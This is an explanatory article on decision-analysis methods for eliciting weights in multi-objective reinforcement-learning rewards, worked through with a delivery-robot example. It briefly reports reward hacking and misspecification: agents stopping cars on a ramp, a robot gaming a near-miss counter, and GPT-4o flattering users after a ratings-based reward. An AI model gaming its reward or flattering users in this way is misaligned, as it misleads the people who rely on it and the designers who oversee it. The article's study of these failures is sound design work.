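# Formal weight elicitation and the design of multi-objective rewards

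## Objectives, attributes, weights and rewards

Reward design means expressing what an AI agent should achieve as a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The people who build the agent usually want several things that conflict. A delivery robot should be quick, cheap to run and careful around pedestrians, but it can often be quicker by being less careful. Someone has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, or the reward will set that trade-off without anyone having chosen it.

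Formal weight elicitation is a family of interview methods for choosing weights deliberately. Decision analysts, who help governments and companies choose between options with competing merits, developed the questions, the checks on the answers and the theory of when the answers can be added together. Reward designers mostly adjust the weights by trial and error instead, until the trained agent's behavior looks right.

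A reward for driving has to account for many attributes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car, from cyclists to the agency that maintains the road. A designer has to identify all of these, choose a measure for each, and combine the measures into one real number. Developers of language models face the same task. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes scoring a model's answers during training for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and adds that the relative weighting of these signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

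### Where the methods came from

Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the theory behind decision analysis at least to the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people judge a gamble by its expected utility rather than its average payout, and Thomas Bayes worked out how to revise a probability after an observation. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few axioms in effect maximizes the expected value of some numerical utility. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to gambles whose probabilities are not given. In the same year, Ward Edwards published a survey that introduced the theory to fellow psychologists, who began to study how far people depart from it. Ronald Howard, at Stanford, first used the name "decision analysis" in 1966.

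Scoring options that differ in several respects took further work. In the 1960s, Peter Fishburn and others worked out when the score for a whole outcome can be split into a function for each attribute and a constant that sets that attribute's share (Dyer and Smith, *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*, 2021). In 1967 Fishburn reviewed 24 methods for estimating such scores. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gathered the theory, the interview techniques and a set of real applications in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which became the standard text of multi-attribute utility theory. Analysts later applied the theory to police patrols, power-plant sites and solar-energy research. A 1998 model for comparing future air and space forces had 134 attributes, and 200 military experts specified the attributes and their weights.

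Edwards pressed for simpler questions that busy officials could answer, and with Detlof von Winterfeldt wrote *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call it a classic and cite it for the common origins of decision analysis and the psychology of judgment. In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed a different method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process. A person compares criteria two at a time, stating which matters more and how strongly, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. The method is very widely used, but many decision analysts object to it, in part because its usual questions about importance omit the range of each criterion, which a weight depends on.

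### Describing what someone wants

An *objective* is something a person wants more or less of, such as short trips or few accidents. A *fundamental objective* is one the person wants for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a *means objective* is one the person wants only because it serves another. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why the person wants each one. Shi and Knox (2026) apply this method to driving in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. A driver wants to avoid traffic in order to save time, and to avoid tolls in order to save money, so only saving time and saving money count as fundamental objectives.

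The answer can differ from person to person. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a house buyer. A buyer who cares about the total cost of a house has no separate reason to care about maintenance costs, because the total already includes them. But a buyer who would be proud of a house that costs little to maintain, and would enjoy telling friends about it, also wants low maintenance costs for their own sake.

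An *attribute* is a measure of how far an outcome meets an objective, such as minutes per trip. Its *range* runs from the worst to the best level that an analyst considers when eliciting a weight. A *value function* turns each level in the range into a score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The function need not be a straight line. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis response centre, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a 100-point scale, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

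A *weight* is the value of moving one attribute from worst to best in its range, relative to the same move on the others. Analysts usually scale the weights so that they sum to 1. The *additive model* multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds the results:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is the score from a value function and each w is a weight. An outcome with every attribute at its worst scores 0, and one with every attribute at its best scores 1. Strictly, such a V ranks outcomes that are certain. Once the outcomes are uncertain, as Abbas explains, choosing well requires a *utility function*, which also captures the person's attitude to risk.

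### A delivery robot

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. Its managers care about pedestrian safety, delivery speed and energy cost. They choose an attribute to measure each one, state the range of values they expect it to take across trips, and answer an analyst's questions about how much they value moving each attribute from the worst end of its range to the best.

| Attribute | Worst | Best | Weight | Weight divided by range |
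|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses per trip | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 per near miss |
| Trip time | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.30 | 0.015 per minute |
| Energy cost per trip | $3 | $1 | 0.20 | 0.10 per dollar |

These weights are the managers', and a pedestrian who shares the pavement with the robots might give different ones. Knox and colleagues consider deciding whose interests to include, and how much weight to give them, one of the basic difficulties of reward design.

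The last column of the table takes a little algebra. Assume that every value function is a straight line. A trip with n near misses then has a safety value of (5 − n)/5, and multiplying by the weight of 0.50 gives 0.50 − 0.10n. So each near miss costs 0.10, which is the weight divided by the range. The same steps give 0.30/20 = 0.015 for each minute and 0.20/2 = 0.10 for each dollar. For a trip with n near misses that lasts t minutes and uses c dollars of energy, the whole score is

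V = 1.4 − 0.10n − 0.015t − 0.10c

A trip that has five near misses, takes 40 minutes and costs $3 scores 0, as it should, and a trip that has no near misses, takes 20 minutes and costs $1 scores 1.

We need four terms from reinforcement learning to turn this score into something an agent can learn from. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A *trajectory* is one complete run, here a single delivery from depot to door. The *reward function* gives the agent a number at each step, and the *return* is the total of those numbers over the trajectory, possibly with later rewards discounted. Knox and colleagues point out that the undiscounted return is what decision theorists call the utility of an outcome. A score that an analyst elicits for whole trips can therefore be given to the robot step by step. The robot loses 0.10 at each near miss, 0.015 for each minute on the road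 and 0.10 for each dollar of electricity. Over one trip these rewards add up to V − 1.4. Because 1.4 is the same for every trip, the return ranks trips exactly as V does.

The ratio of two of the coefficients is an exchange rate. Dividing 0.10 by 0.015 gives about 6.7, so avoiding one near miss is worth about 6.7 minutes of delay. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) calls this kind of rate a value trade-off, meaning how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another.

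At this rate, a 30-minute trip with no near miss scores 0.75 and a 24-minute trip with one scores 0.74, if both use $2 of energy. The slower trip scores higher because saving six minutes raises the score slightly less than a near miss lowers it. If the faster trip took 23 minutes, it would score 0.755 and rank above the slower one. If managers find that result unacceptable, the weights 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 do not reflect their priorities.

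With straight-line value functions, the exchange rate is also the same everywhere. The fifth near miss is equivalent to 6.7 minutes, just as the first is, whether the trip is running early or late. This is a strong assumption about what the managers want, and it holds only under conditions that an analyst has to check.

The absolute size of the coefficients does not reflect preferences. Shi and Knox note that multiplying a linear reward by any positive number does not change how it ranks trajectories. The managers' reward could just as well subtract one point per minute, 6.7 points per near miss and 6.7 points per dollar. Three weights therefore express only two independent judgments, both about exchange rates.

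### Why a weight needs a range

People rarely state their preferences as exchange rates. They might say that safety is twice as important as speed, which doesn't specify the preference completely enough for a reward designer to use.

If the sentence means that near misses should get twice the weight of trip time, then one near miss is worth an amount of trip time equal to twice the range of trip time divided by the range of near misses. That amount depends on ranges that the speaker never mentioned.

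| Range of near misses | Range of trip time | Worth of one near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 20 to 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 0 to 1 | 20 to 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 0 to 50 | 20 to 40 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 0 to 5 | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 minutes |

Two robots can follow the same instruction and still behave very differently. One will wait 40 minutes to avoid frightening a pedestrian, while the other will wait only 48 seconds.

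If the managers' exchange rates stay fixed, the weights must change when a range changes. Suppose better sensors mean that no trip will have more than one near miss. The range shrinks from 0–5 to 0–1, so the full move from worst to best on safety is now worth 0.10, against 0.30 for time and 0.20 for energy. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights become 0.17 for near misses, 0.50 for trip time and 0.33 for energy cost. Safety now has the smallest weight instead of the largest, even though the managers care about pedestrians as much as before and one near miss is still worth 6.7 minutes. If they had kept the old weights with the new range, the robot would have treated one near miss as equal to 33 minutes.

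This mistake is common enough that British government analysts have written rules against it. The Government Analysis Function attributes it to inexperienced practitioners who ask for weights by reading out the names of the criteria, and it rejects the practice as invalid. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which supplements the Treasury's Green Book on appraisal, gives the example of a family choosing a car. The family cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight in that decision because it does little to separate them. Experiments on how well people adjust their weights when an analyst changes a criterion's range have had discouraging results.

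Ranges are also harder to set for a reward than for a family choosing from a list of cars. An analyst with a fixed list can use its worst and best options as the ends of each range, which the Government Analysis Function's guide calls a local scale. A learning agent has no such list, because it produces new trajectories throughout training, and the worst trip in the first hour may be far outside anything seen in the last. If the ranges followed the agent's current behaviour, the exchange rates would change from one week to the next. The designer therefore has to fix the ranges beforehand, on what the guide calls a global scale, and then convert the weights into coefficients per unit. The resulting reward contains the coefficients but not the ranges, and the coefficients still apply outside those ranges. A seventh near miss therefore lowers the robot's reward by another 0.10, although nobody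 asked the managers about trips that bad.

### Three ways to get the specification wrong

The robot will pursue whatever the managers write down. Part of that is bound to be a *proxy*, a measure used in place of what someone wants because it is easier to observe. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. Misspecification can lead to *unintended optimization*, in which a rise in the specified reward comes with behaviour the designers did not want. One form of this is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the gap between the two rankings. The gap can come from the weights, the list of attributes, or the measure chosen for an attribute.

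Wrong weights are the easiest fault to picture. If the robot's coefficient on time is doubled to 0.03, a near miss counts the same as only 3.3 minutes of travel. The 24-minute trip with one near miss then beats the 30-minute trip with none, and the robot learns to squeeze past people. A designer can also shift the balance by adding a term, without changing any existing coefficient. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after training that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Its early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. OpenAI also observed that user ratings can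 favour agreeable answers, which is a fault in the measure rather than the weights.

The list of attributes can be incomplete. The managers' reward, for example, leaves out damaged parcels and wheelchair users who cannot get past a robot parked across the pavement. Knox and colleagues point out that an outcome left out of a reward function has no effect on the reward. Omitting an attribute is therefore mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero. Whether an attribute is on the list still matters in an interview, because a manager can answer a question about blocked pavements but will not raise the subject when asked only about near misses and minutes.

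A list of objectives can also contain too much, usually a means objective listed among the ends. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 had rewards for behaviour that their designers thought would help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Even a small reward of this kind can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a mathematical example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward but then commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state. If the agent also gets a small reward for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the policy with the highest average reward stays in that intermediate state.

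The measure can be wrong even when the list and the weights are right. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control some of the cars in a simulated motorway merge. The aim was a short average commute, but the reward used the cars' average speed, which sounds equivalent. Small models learned to merge, slightly disturbing the traffic. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp permanently, which let the more numerous cars on the main road keep up their speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

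OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the company's account of why its language models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers with those words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Playfulness was a reasonable objective, but the reward for it also favored a verbal tic, which training then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting.

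Pan and colleagues sort such errors differently. Their *misweighting* is the same as wrong weights. They call an error *ontological* when the reward captures the right concept through a different quantity, such as speed instead of commuting time. An error of *scope* occurs when the reward measures the right quantity in too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Both are wrong measures in the terms used here. But they also classify as ontological the error in a simulated pandemic policy whose reward ignores the political cost of restrictions. When preparing to elicit weights, this error is better treated as a gap in the list of attributes, because the repair is to add an attribute and ask the decision maker for its weight.

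The distinction matters most when something has gone wrong, since one symptom can have any of the three causes. Suppose the delivery robots keep brushing past pedestrians, and the managers respond by doubling the penalty for near misses. If the old penalty was too low, that helps. If people mind a robot passing close behind them even when there is no risk of collision, the list of attributes is missing one for this, and the larger penalty helps only by accident. If the software counts a near miss each time the emergency brake fires, the robot can lower its count by braking less, and doubling the penalty doubles the incentive to do so.

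## How decision analysts ask for weights

The delivery robot's weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 came from an interview, which an analyst can run in several ways. Some questions make the managers think about amounts, such as five near misses or 20 minutes, while others let them answer from a general feeling that safety is important. A manager with perfectly clear preferences would reach the same weights by any sound method, but experimenters find that real people's weights change with the method.

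### Swing weighting

The analyst first describes a trip with every attribute at its worst level, which means five near misses, 40 minutes and $3 of energy. The managers imagine they must accept this trip but can change one attribute to its best level. They pick the improvement they want most, and the analyst gives it 100 points. Then they rate the other improvements against it.

| Hypothetical trip | Near misses | Time | Energy | Points | Weight |
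|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at its worst | 5 | 40 minutes | $3 | 0 | |
| Safety improved | 0 | 40 minutes | $3 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Speed improved | 5 | 20 minutes | $3 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Energy improved | 5 | 40 minutes | $1 | 40 | 0.20 |

The points add up to 200, so each weight is its points divided by 200. The 60 means the managers think saving 20 minutes is worth 60% as much as removing five near misses. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to have people rank the improvements before rating them, because people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings.

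The ratings also imply that improving speed and energy together is worth exactly as much as improving safety, since 60 and 40 make 100, though the managers have not said so. Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, recommends checking such implications. Here the analyst would ask the managers to choose between a trip with no near misses that takes 40 minutes and costs $3, and a trip with five near misses that takes 20 minutes and costs $1. If they find the second trip plainly worse, they rated speed and energy too high, or their preferences do not add up the way the model assumes.

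Pape used swing weighting to find out which human-resources decisions most deserve better data. A decision such as whom to hire has no natural scale from worst to best, so Pape defined each swing as an organization's move from average to the top 10% at making that decision. The 24 professionals who took part arranged cards on large sheets of paper instead of filling in tables. On average, they took 10 minutes to weight the broadest groups of activities, 25 minutes for the processes within them and 30 minutes for the 55 individual decisions.

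Grouping keeps a long list like this manageable. People first rate the swings within each group, giving the top one 100 points. They then compare the top swings of different groups to put all the points on one scale.

Swing weighting assumes that people can judge how much more they value one improvement than another. But a manager may be sure that safety comes first and not know whether speed deserves 60 points or 45.

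### The trade-off method

Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off method needs only choices between outcomes. The analyst describes two trips that both use $2 of energy. The fast one takes 20 minutes and has five near misses, while the slow one takes 40 minutes and has fewer. The managers choose the slow trip if it has one near miss and the fast trip if the slow one has four. The analyst tries numbers in between until the managers cannot choose, which happens when the slow trip has two.

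At that point the two trips must have the same score. The fast trip gets the full weight of time and nothing for safety. The slow trip gets nothing for time, and for safety it gets the value of cutting near misses from five to two, which is 3/5 on a straight-line value function. So

w(time) = 0.6 × w(safety)

A full improvement in time is worth as much as removing three near misses, so w(time) = 0.6 × w(safety). The analyst repeats the exercise for energy and finds that saving $2 is worth as much as removing two, so w(energy) = 0.4 × w(safety). Because the weights sum to 1, w(safety) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1, and the weights are again 0.50 for safety, 0.30 for time and 0.20 for energy.

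The analyst must first establish the value function for near misses, because the calculation depends on it. The Government Analysis Function recommends bisection, in which the person names the level halfway in value between worst and best, and then the halfway point of each half. Suppose the managers care most about eliminating the worst trips, so that going from five near misses to three gives half the value and going from five to two gives 70%. The same two indifference answers would give weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

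The method also assumes that an attribute held equal in a comparison doesn't affect the answer. Both trips used $2 of energy, and the managers should have given the same answer if both had used $1 or $3. According to the guide, analysts should take it seriously if a manager says "it depends how much energy they use", because this may mean that a weighted sum is the wrong model.

### Pricing out

If one of the attributes is money, the analyst can convert the others into it. The managers say how much extra they would spend on energy to avoid one near miss, and how much to save one minute. Answers of $1 and 15 cents would match their weights. Multiplying these amounts by the ranges makes the full improvement in safety worth $5 and the full improvement in time worth $3, compared with $2 for energy. Dividing each by the $10 total gives the same weights as before.

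Weights are easier to dispute when they are expressed as prices. A manager who was comfortable with a weight of 0.50 for safety may be appalled to learn that the robot will frighten a pedestrian to save $1.01, and it is better to discover this before training.

But a price depends on who is paying, and the managers' price for a near miss is what the company would give up to avoid one. The pedestrian has no say. When a benefit has no market price, economists often ask a sample of citizens what they would pay for it. The Government Analysis Function recommends using weights for benefits that can't be priced convincingly, and it keeps costs out of the weighted score so that officials can compare the benefits with the costs afterwards. Reward designers usually can't keep costs separate, because the energy bill has to go into the same reward as everything else.

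### Rating importance directly

The quickest way to get weights is to have the managers rate the importance of each objective from 0 to 10. If they rate safety 10, speed 6 and energy 4, dividing each rating by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, as before. In a variant called point allocation, the managers divide 100 points among the objectives.

The match is a coincidence, because the question left out the ranges. Point allocation has the same defect. It forces the managers to take points from one objective to give them to another, but they are still comparing the objectives by name, without specific amounts of each.

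Pape adds that people interpret the rating scale differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 8. The fix is to state the worst and best levels in the question and ask about the change from worst to best, which turns the exercise into swing weighting.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

In Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people compare objectives two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means no preference, 3 a moderate preference for one of them, 5 a strong one, 7 a very strong one and 9 an extreme one. Suppose the managers answer 2 for safety over speed, 2 for speed over energy and 3 for safety over energy. The analyst enters these answers in a matrix, with their reciprocals below the diagonal.

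| | Safety | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Energy | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the answers fitted together perfectly, every entry would be the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the matrix by the list of weights would return the same list times 3, the number of objectives. These answers do not quite fit, because 2 × 2 is 4 and the managers said 3. Saaty's solution is to use the principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights w for which

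Aw = λw

where A is the matrix and λ is a single number. With three objectives there is a shortcut: multiply the entries in each row, take the cube root, and scale the results to sum to 1. The cube roots are 1.82, 1 and 0.55, and the weights are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

λ measures how much the answers conflict. It equals the number of objectives, n, when the answers agree perfectly and is larger otherwise. Here λ is 3.009, so the *consistency index*, (λ − n)/(n − 1), is about 0.005. Saaty divided this index by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three objectives, to get the *consistency ratio*. The managers' ratio is 0.008, which is within Saaty's limit of 0.10.

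That rule is lenient for a matrix this small. If the two answers of 2 stay fixed, the third can be any whole number from 2 to 9 and the matrix still passes. Over that range, the weight on safety goes from 0.49 to 0.65. A manager who ranked safety and energy on opposite sides of speed and then called them equal would fail the test, but a manager can pass it without having settled on a weight.

The scale also affects the weights. If managers' true weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and they are thinking of the full improvements, they would want to answer 1.67, 1.5 and 2.5. On a whole-number scale, these round up to 2, 2 and 3. Rounding accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of weights.

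A more serious problem is that the usual questions do not mention the full improvements at all. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply the method to a robot much like this one. In their example, someone prefers safety to speed very strongly (7) and to energy extremely (9), and regards speed and energy as equal. The resulting weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with a consistency ratio of 0.01. They suggest that the robot's utility function might multiply these weights by the expected number of collisions, the number of time steps and the watt-hours used. With those units, one collision counts the same as eight time steps. If the programmers made each time step ten times shorter, a collision would count for a tenth as much travel time, even though nobody's answers had changed. Wohlrab and Garlan prefer AHP to swing weighting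 because they consider it more precise, but its eigenvector calculation cannot supply ranges that the questions left out. They leave ways of eliciting each attribute's thresholds to future work.

The Government Analysis Function allows analysts to keep the pairwise format as long as they ask people to compare the swings, for example "How many times more valuable is removing five near misses than saving 20 minutes?"

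### The dispute over rank reversal

AHP can also score the options themselves. People compare the options in pairs on each criterion. The analyst scales the resulting scores to sum to 1 on each criterion, multiplies them by the criterion's weight, and adds up the weighted scores for each option. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding an option can reverse the order of two existing options. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives a small example with two criteria, each weighted one half.

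| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total | Criterion 1 with C added | Criterion 2 with C added | Total with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.50 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 0.38 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.35 |
| C | | | | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0.27 |

A and B tie until C is added, and then A wins, even though C is no better than B on either criterion. The judgments comparing A and B haven't changed. B is still three times as good as A on the first criterion, and A is still three times as good as B on the second. But making room for C shrinks their scores by a third on the first criterion and by only a fifth on the second, so B loses more because its strength is on the first.

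A weight depends on the range of the scores, so the weights should have changed when the scores were rescaled, but they stayed at one half. In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) calls the method's rankings arbitrary for this reason: it assumes that people can weight the criteria without considering the options being compared.

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) works through a larger case in which one option leads another by 0.523 to 0.477, then trails it by 0.321 to 0.346 once a third is added. Removing a criterion on which the first two options tie also reverses their order. The paper shows that either of two repairs prevents the reversal caused by adding an option. The analyst can keep the old scores and measure the new option on the existing scale, even if the total then exceeds 1, or can adjust the weights whenever the scores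 are rescaled.

Saaty held that some rank reversals are legitimate. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) borrow an example about a woman choosing between two hats. She slightly prefers the first until the shop assistant finds another one just like it. Now she may buy the second, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. The three argue that an option can lose value by becoming common, so a method that never allows reversals is wrong about such cases. AHP therefore has a distributive mode, in which the scores sum to 1, for choices where uniqueness matters, and an ideal mode for choices where it does not. The ideal mode measures every option against a fixed best one and preserves the ranking.

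Schoner had already answered the argument from scarcity by saying that if being unusual matters, it should be one of the criteria. Otherwise the method penalizes options that happen to score alike. For example, someone who prefers tennis to golf may add hiking to the options, rate it the same as tennis on enjoyment and exercise, and find that the method now ranks golf first. Saaty and colleagues object that a criterion for how common an option is would make each option's score depend on which others are present, whereas most multi-criteria methods assume it does not.

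For a delivery robot, the critics have the better case. How much a trip is worth to managers and pedestrians does not depend on how many similar trips the robot could have made. A designer who takes only the weights from AHP and uses them as fixed coefficients also avoids the reversals, since a new trajectory cannot change the score of an old one. The meaning of the weights is still disputed. Saaty and colleagues hold that weights express importance, which a criterion can have apart from any particular options, and they reject the view that weights are only scaling constants. Schoner, writing about houses, replies that "which is more important, location or size?" has no answer in the abstract. A reward designer has to side with Schoner, because the weights will multiply near misses and minutes and so must be scaling constants.

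### Fewer or easier questions

AHP becomes laborious as the list of objectives grows, because n objectives make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, cuts this to 2n − 3 comparisons. People name the most and the least important objective, compare the most important with each of the others, and compare each of the others with the least important. A computer then finds the weights that minimize the largest disagreement with these answers. With three objectives, both methods need three comparisons. For the managers' answers of 2, 2 and 3, the linear version of the method gives weights of 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The usual questions again concern importance, so the analyst has to add the objectives' ranges.

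People who cannot put numbers on their preferences may still be able to rank the swings. *Rank-order centroid* weights turn a ranking into numbers by taking the average of all the sets of weights that agree with it. The objective in position i out of n gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

For the robot, the weights are (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611 for safety, (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278 for speed and (1/3)/3 = 0.111 for energy. Edwards and Hutton Barron based a simplified weighting method on this formula in 1994.

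The managers' ranking implies only that removing five near misses is worth at least as much as saving 20 minutes, so one near miss is worth at least four minutes. The formula gives a value of 8.8 minutes, while the managers' own exchange rate is 6.7. An agent will optimize for the formula's value as strongly as it would for one that someone had chosen.

PAPRIKA, short for "Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives", gets more information from simple choices. The analyst divides each attribute into a few levels, and software presents pairs of outcomes that differ on only two attributes. The managers might choose between no near misses in 40 minutes and five near misses in 20 minutes, with the same energy cost. After each answer, the software works out which other choices follow from it and skips them. Finally, it assigns points to each level that reproduce all the answers.

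With this skipping, around 95 answers are usually enough for eight attributes with four levels each, which allow 65,536 outcomes and about two billion pairs that require a judgment. With only two levels per attribute, the answers may not determine the weights precisely. For example, the managers prefer the swing in safety to the swing in speed, prefer speed to energy, and are indifferent between safety and the other two combined. That fixes the weight on safety at 0.50, but the weight on speed could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.50. More levels narrow this range but require more questions.

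### Comparing the methods

The counts below leave out the work of establishing value functions and any questions an analyst adds as a check. The larger number of attributes, 11, matches the number in the applied study described below.

| Method | Answers for 3 attributes | Answers for 11 attributes | Ranges in the question? | Can the answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating or point allocation | 3 | 11 | No | No |
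| Swing weighting | 1 choice, 2 ratings | 1 choice, 10 ratings | Yes | Only with extra questions |
| Trade-off method | 2 indifference points | 10 indifference points | Yes | Only with extra questions |
| Pricing out, with money on the list | 2 prices | 10 prices | When prices become weights | Only with extra questions |
| AHP | 3 | 55 | Not usually | Yes |
| Best-worst method | 3 | 19 | Not usually | Yes |
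| Rank-order centroid | 1 ranking | 1 ranking | If people rank swings | No |
| PAPRIKA | Depends on the levels | Depends on the levels | Yes, as levels | Rarely, since implied choices are skipped |

Two answers are enough to calculate three weights, but an interview that stops there produces weights whether or not the managers understood the questions. Further answers are useful because they can conflict with the first two and so reveal a misunderstanding. The main advantage of AHP and the best-worst method is that they include redundant questions by design, but an analyst can get the same benefit from swing weighting or the trade-off method by adding a few questions. Consistency checks will not reveal that the managers were imagining different ranges.

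Swing weighting, with some trade-off questions as a check, is therefore a sensible default for a reward. It needs few answers, and each answer is about a stated change that the robot could cause.

### An elicitation in practice

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used swing weighting to help plan a carbon-free energy supply for Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus with 37,600 students. They first interviewed 16 people about what they wanted from the system and condensed the answers into 11 attributes, including investment cost, exposure to energy price changes and the number of truck deliveries to campus. A computer model then generated 691 feasible energy systems. The researchers calculated how each system performed and recorded the best and worst levels of every attribute, allowing for uncertainty, before they asked anyone for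 weights.

This order of work suits reward design too. A robot's designers can simulate many different policies, record the extremes, and use them to set the ranges before the interviews begin.

Twelve people took part in the second round, two of them answering jointly. They included university managers, student and staff representatives, energy experts and a member of a climate group. Most gave economic performance the largest weight and quality of life on campus the smallest, but the weights for economic performance, the environment and security of supply varied widely between participants. When the researchers ranked all 691 systems by each person's preferences, no system ranked first for everyone. People with similar rankings often came from different stakeholder groups, so asking one representative per group would have been a poor substitute for asking each person.

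Two of the responses show what can go wrong even with a careful procedure. One person gave the diversity of energy sources a weight of zero because more kinds of technology would require more staff. But staffing was a separate attribute, and a swing weight is meant to reflect the value of a change with everything else held fixed, so this person seems to have counted staffing twice. Another, with long professional experience in the field, declined to weight the environmental objectives because the chosen attributes did not allow a general statement of preference. A rating form would probably have recorded a number from each without the reasons.

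The interviewers also tested whether the weighted scores could be added together. They described hypothetical energy systems in which a strong result on one objective made up for a weak result on another, and asked whether the systems were equally good. An additive model implies that they are, but most interviewees disagreed. Bergup and colleagues therefore kept the weights but, instead of a sum, used a formula that penalizes a system for doing badly on any one objective.

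## Errors in elicited weights and how analysts check for them

Most mistakes in an interview are harder to spot than the double counting at Bochum. A manager who gives speed 60 points may have compared 20 minutes with five near misses, as the question asked, or may just feel that speed matters somewhat less than safety. To tell these apart, experimenters change the question in a way that should change the weights by a known amount, or not at all, and check whether people's answers match.

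### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose a new depot shortens the robot's longest trips, so trip times range from 20 to 30 minutes instead of 20 to 40. The managers value each minute as much as before, so the full improvement in speed is worth 0.15 instead of 0.30. After rescaling, the weights should be about 0.59 for safety, 0.18 for speed and 0.24 for energy. If the managers repeat their old weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, each minute counts twice as much as it should, and a near miss is worth 3.3 minutes instead of 6.7.

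Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on whether people adjust an attribute's weight when its range changes. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the tasks. People weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation, which ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should double the weight of vacation relative to salary. When people rated importance directly, the weight did not rise. Swing and trade-off weights rose, but by less than they should have.

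Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found the same shortfall with two other procedures. It was smaller when they inferred weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 if people leave their weights unchanged when the range changes and 1 if they adjust them fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected the published results. Von Nitzsch and Weber's average was 0.34, and Fischer's results are in the table below. The last column applies Fischer's results to the robot's shorter range, treating the index as the share of the required change in the speed-to-safety weight ratio that the managers make.

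| Way of asking | Index | Worth of one near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 6.7 minutes |
| Trade-off method | 0.63 to 0.78 | 4.9 to 5.5 minutes |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 4.8 minutes |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 3.5 minutes |

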